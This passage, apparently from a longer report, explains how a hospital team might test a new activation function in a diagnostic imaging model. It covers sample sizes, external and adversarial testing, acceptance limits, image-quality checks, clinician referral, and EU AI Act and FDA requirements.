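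For a diagnostic model, sensitivity at a fixed specificity is more useful than overall accuracy. The engineer sets each model's threshold on validation data so that, say, 95% of healthy patients get a negative result, and then compares how many ill patients each model finds in the test set. This comparison needs more ill patients than most test sets contain. If two models disagree on 6% of ill patients, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2 points for the difference in sensitivity requires about 580 ill patients. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, that means 58,000 scans, unless the team collects extra cases.

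The team should then test the models on data from external hospitals and on images with simulated corruptions. At the external hospitals, the team should keep the thresholds unchanged, because the model would be deployed with them, and report sensitivity and specificity separately for each site. The simulated corruptions should match the type and severity of faults that the hospital's own scanners produce. It is also worth testing a version of each model trained on such images, since augmentation may help more than either the new component or adversarial training.

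If tampering is part of the threat model, the team should test the new component with both AutoAttack and an attack adapted to that component. They should put the same effort into attacking the old component, because otherwise the one they attacked less hard will seem more robust.

Finally, the team should write down its acceptance limits before anyone sees the results. The limits below are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own.

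| Test | Condition for accepting the new component |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity at 95% specificity, home hospital | At most 2 points below the current model |
| Sensitivity at each external hospital | At most 3 points below the current model, with no more false alarms |
| Sensitivity on realistically degraded images | No more than 2 points below the current model |
| Accuracy under an adapted attack, if tampering is a concern | No more than 2 points below the current model |

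For each condition, the whole confidence interval should lie within the acceptable limit. The component would then fail if the test set had too few ill patients to show that it meets the limit. Meeting these limits only shows that the new component is not much worse. The team still needs a benefit that justifies the change, such as higher sensitivity or a faster model.

### When the results tie

If the new component passes every test but brings no clear benefit, there is a reasonable case for keeping the standard one. Tests find only the failures that someone thought to look for. Researchers have spent more than ten years attacking networks with ReLU, so they know many of the ways these networks fail and have built attacks that expose them. An activation function from a single recent paper may never have been tested against an attack adapted to it, as is the case for RCR-AF. The new component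 may therefore have more undiscovered failures than the standard one, even if their test scores are equal. A standard component is also easier for the next engineer to maintain.

This case is weaker than it looks. Most of the prior testing used small photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, and the results may not apply well to CT scans. Attackers can also copy standard designs more easily, which helped the surrogate attacks of Bortsova and colleagues.

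A strict preference for familiar components would also prevent new ones from building up a record. A hospital can avoid this by running a model with the new component for some months without showing doctors its predictions, and comparing those predictions with the eventual diagnoses.

When two components perform equally well, it is sensible to choose the more familiar one, but familiarity is a poor reason to reject a component that performs better. If a new model reliably finds three more of every hundred ill patients and also does well in the other tests, keeping the old model means missing those three patients.

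### Checking the image or asking a clinician

Sometimes the best response to fragile predictions is to improve the model's inputs rather than the model itself. An automatic quality check can reject a blurred scan before the patient leaves, so that staff can repeat it.

Such a check doesn't have to be very good to change the decision. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 images are degraded, and that the check catches 80% of the degraded images and wrongly rejects 5% of the clean ones. (These rates are invented.) It rejects 320 degraded images and 30 clean ones. Of the 650 that remain, 80 are degraded, or about 12%. The share of degraded images was above the break-even point for both the tissue and the retinal task before the check and is now below both, so the ordinary model is the better choice. However, the 350 rejected images need a repeat scan or a doctor's attention.

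The hospital could also send the rejected images to a robust model and the rest to an ordinary one. If the check were perfect and 40% of images were degraded, this would give an average of 71.4% on the tissue task, compared with 63.1% for the ordinary model alone and 64.0% for the robust one. However, the hospital would have to maintain and validate two models.

The other main alternative is to refer cases to a clinician. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, describe several degrees of human oversight. In the one closest to ordinary medical practice, the system suggests possible diagnoses, and a physician reviews them and decides. In a looser one, a person monitors the system and steps in only when something goes wrong. They caution that close collaboration of the first kind is often impossible or even undesirable. A screening programme, for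 example, may have bought the model because it has too few radiologists to read every scan.

A hospital can save radiologists' time by referring only the scans on which the model's confidence is low. This works if confidence falls when the model is likely to be wrong, which the team has to test on degraded images as well as clean ones. Training with TRADES, a robust training method, can also change the number of referrals because it tends to lower confidence.

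Neither checking image quality nor referring low-confidence cases to a physician is a defence against deliberate tampering. An adversarial image can look sharp enough to pass the quality check, and the model may misclassify it with high confidence, so it would not be referred. Having a physician read every scan offers more protection, because a perturbation that fools a network usually leaves the visible signs of disease in place.

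### What European law requires

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

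The Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so an engineer who looks only under "robustness" may miss the relevant clause. The clause, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for measures against such inputs "where appropriate".

Article 15 doesn't set a minimum for standard or robust accuracy, or specify which norm and budget an adversarial test should use. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those used in machine-learning research. Until technical standards fill that gap, manufacturers have to choose and defend their own limits.

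Most medical AI counts as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the category covers AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if an outside body must assess the device. That includes most diagnostic imaging software, but can exclude some low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. Device makers had lobbied to be regulated only under medical device law, but the final text made a similar change only for machinery.

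The EU may still narrow the requirements before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, because product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing also points to a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make the medical device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

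A device already on the market before 2 August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A manufacturer that replaces an activation function in 2029 may therefore have to show that the whole device meets Article 15. Whether the replacement counts as significant would probably depend on how much it alters the device's behaviour. Manufacturers thus have some reason to choose a component early, or to keep an old one even when a better one exists.

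### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has less settled guidance. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device and what a manufacturer should submit before selling it. The January 2025 document is still a draft, labelled "Not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, published on 1 October 2026, include a final version.

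The FDA issued its final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. According to the trade publication 24x7 Magazine, the guidance makes recommendations on device design, labelling and documentation, and addresses the legal requirements for "cyber devices" under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Both documents contain non-binding recommendations, so neither can set a legal minimum for robust accuracy. Without an official figure to meet, a manufacturer has to argue that its model is robust enough for the device's intended use and the likely threats. That argument is easier to believe if the manufacturer wrote down its limits before testing.

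The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that describe future changes to a model in advance. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a manufacturer with such a plan can update the software after clearance or approval without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers. Other changes can still require one. A manufacturer that expects to replace a component should therefore ask the FDA early whether a plan could cover the change and which tests the new version would have to pass.
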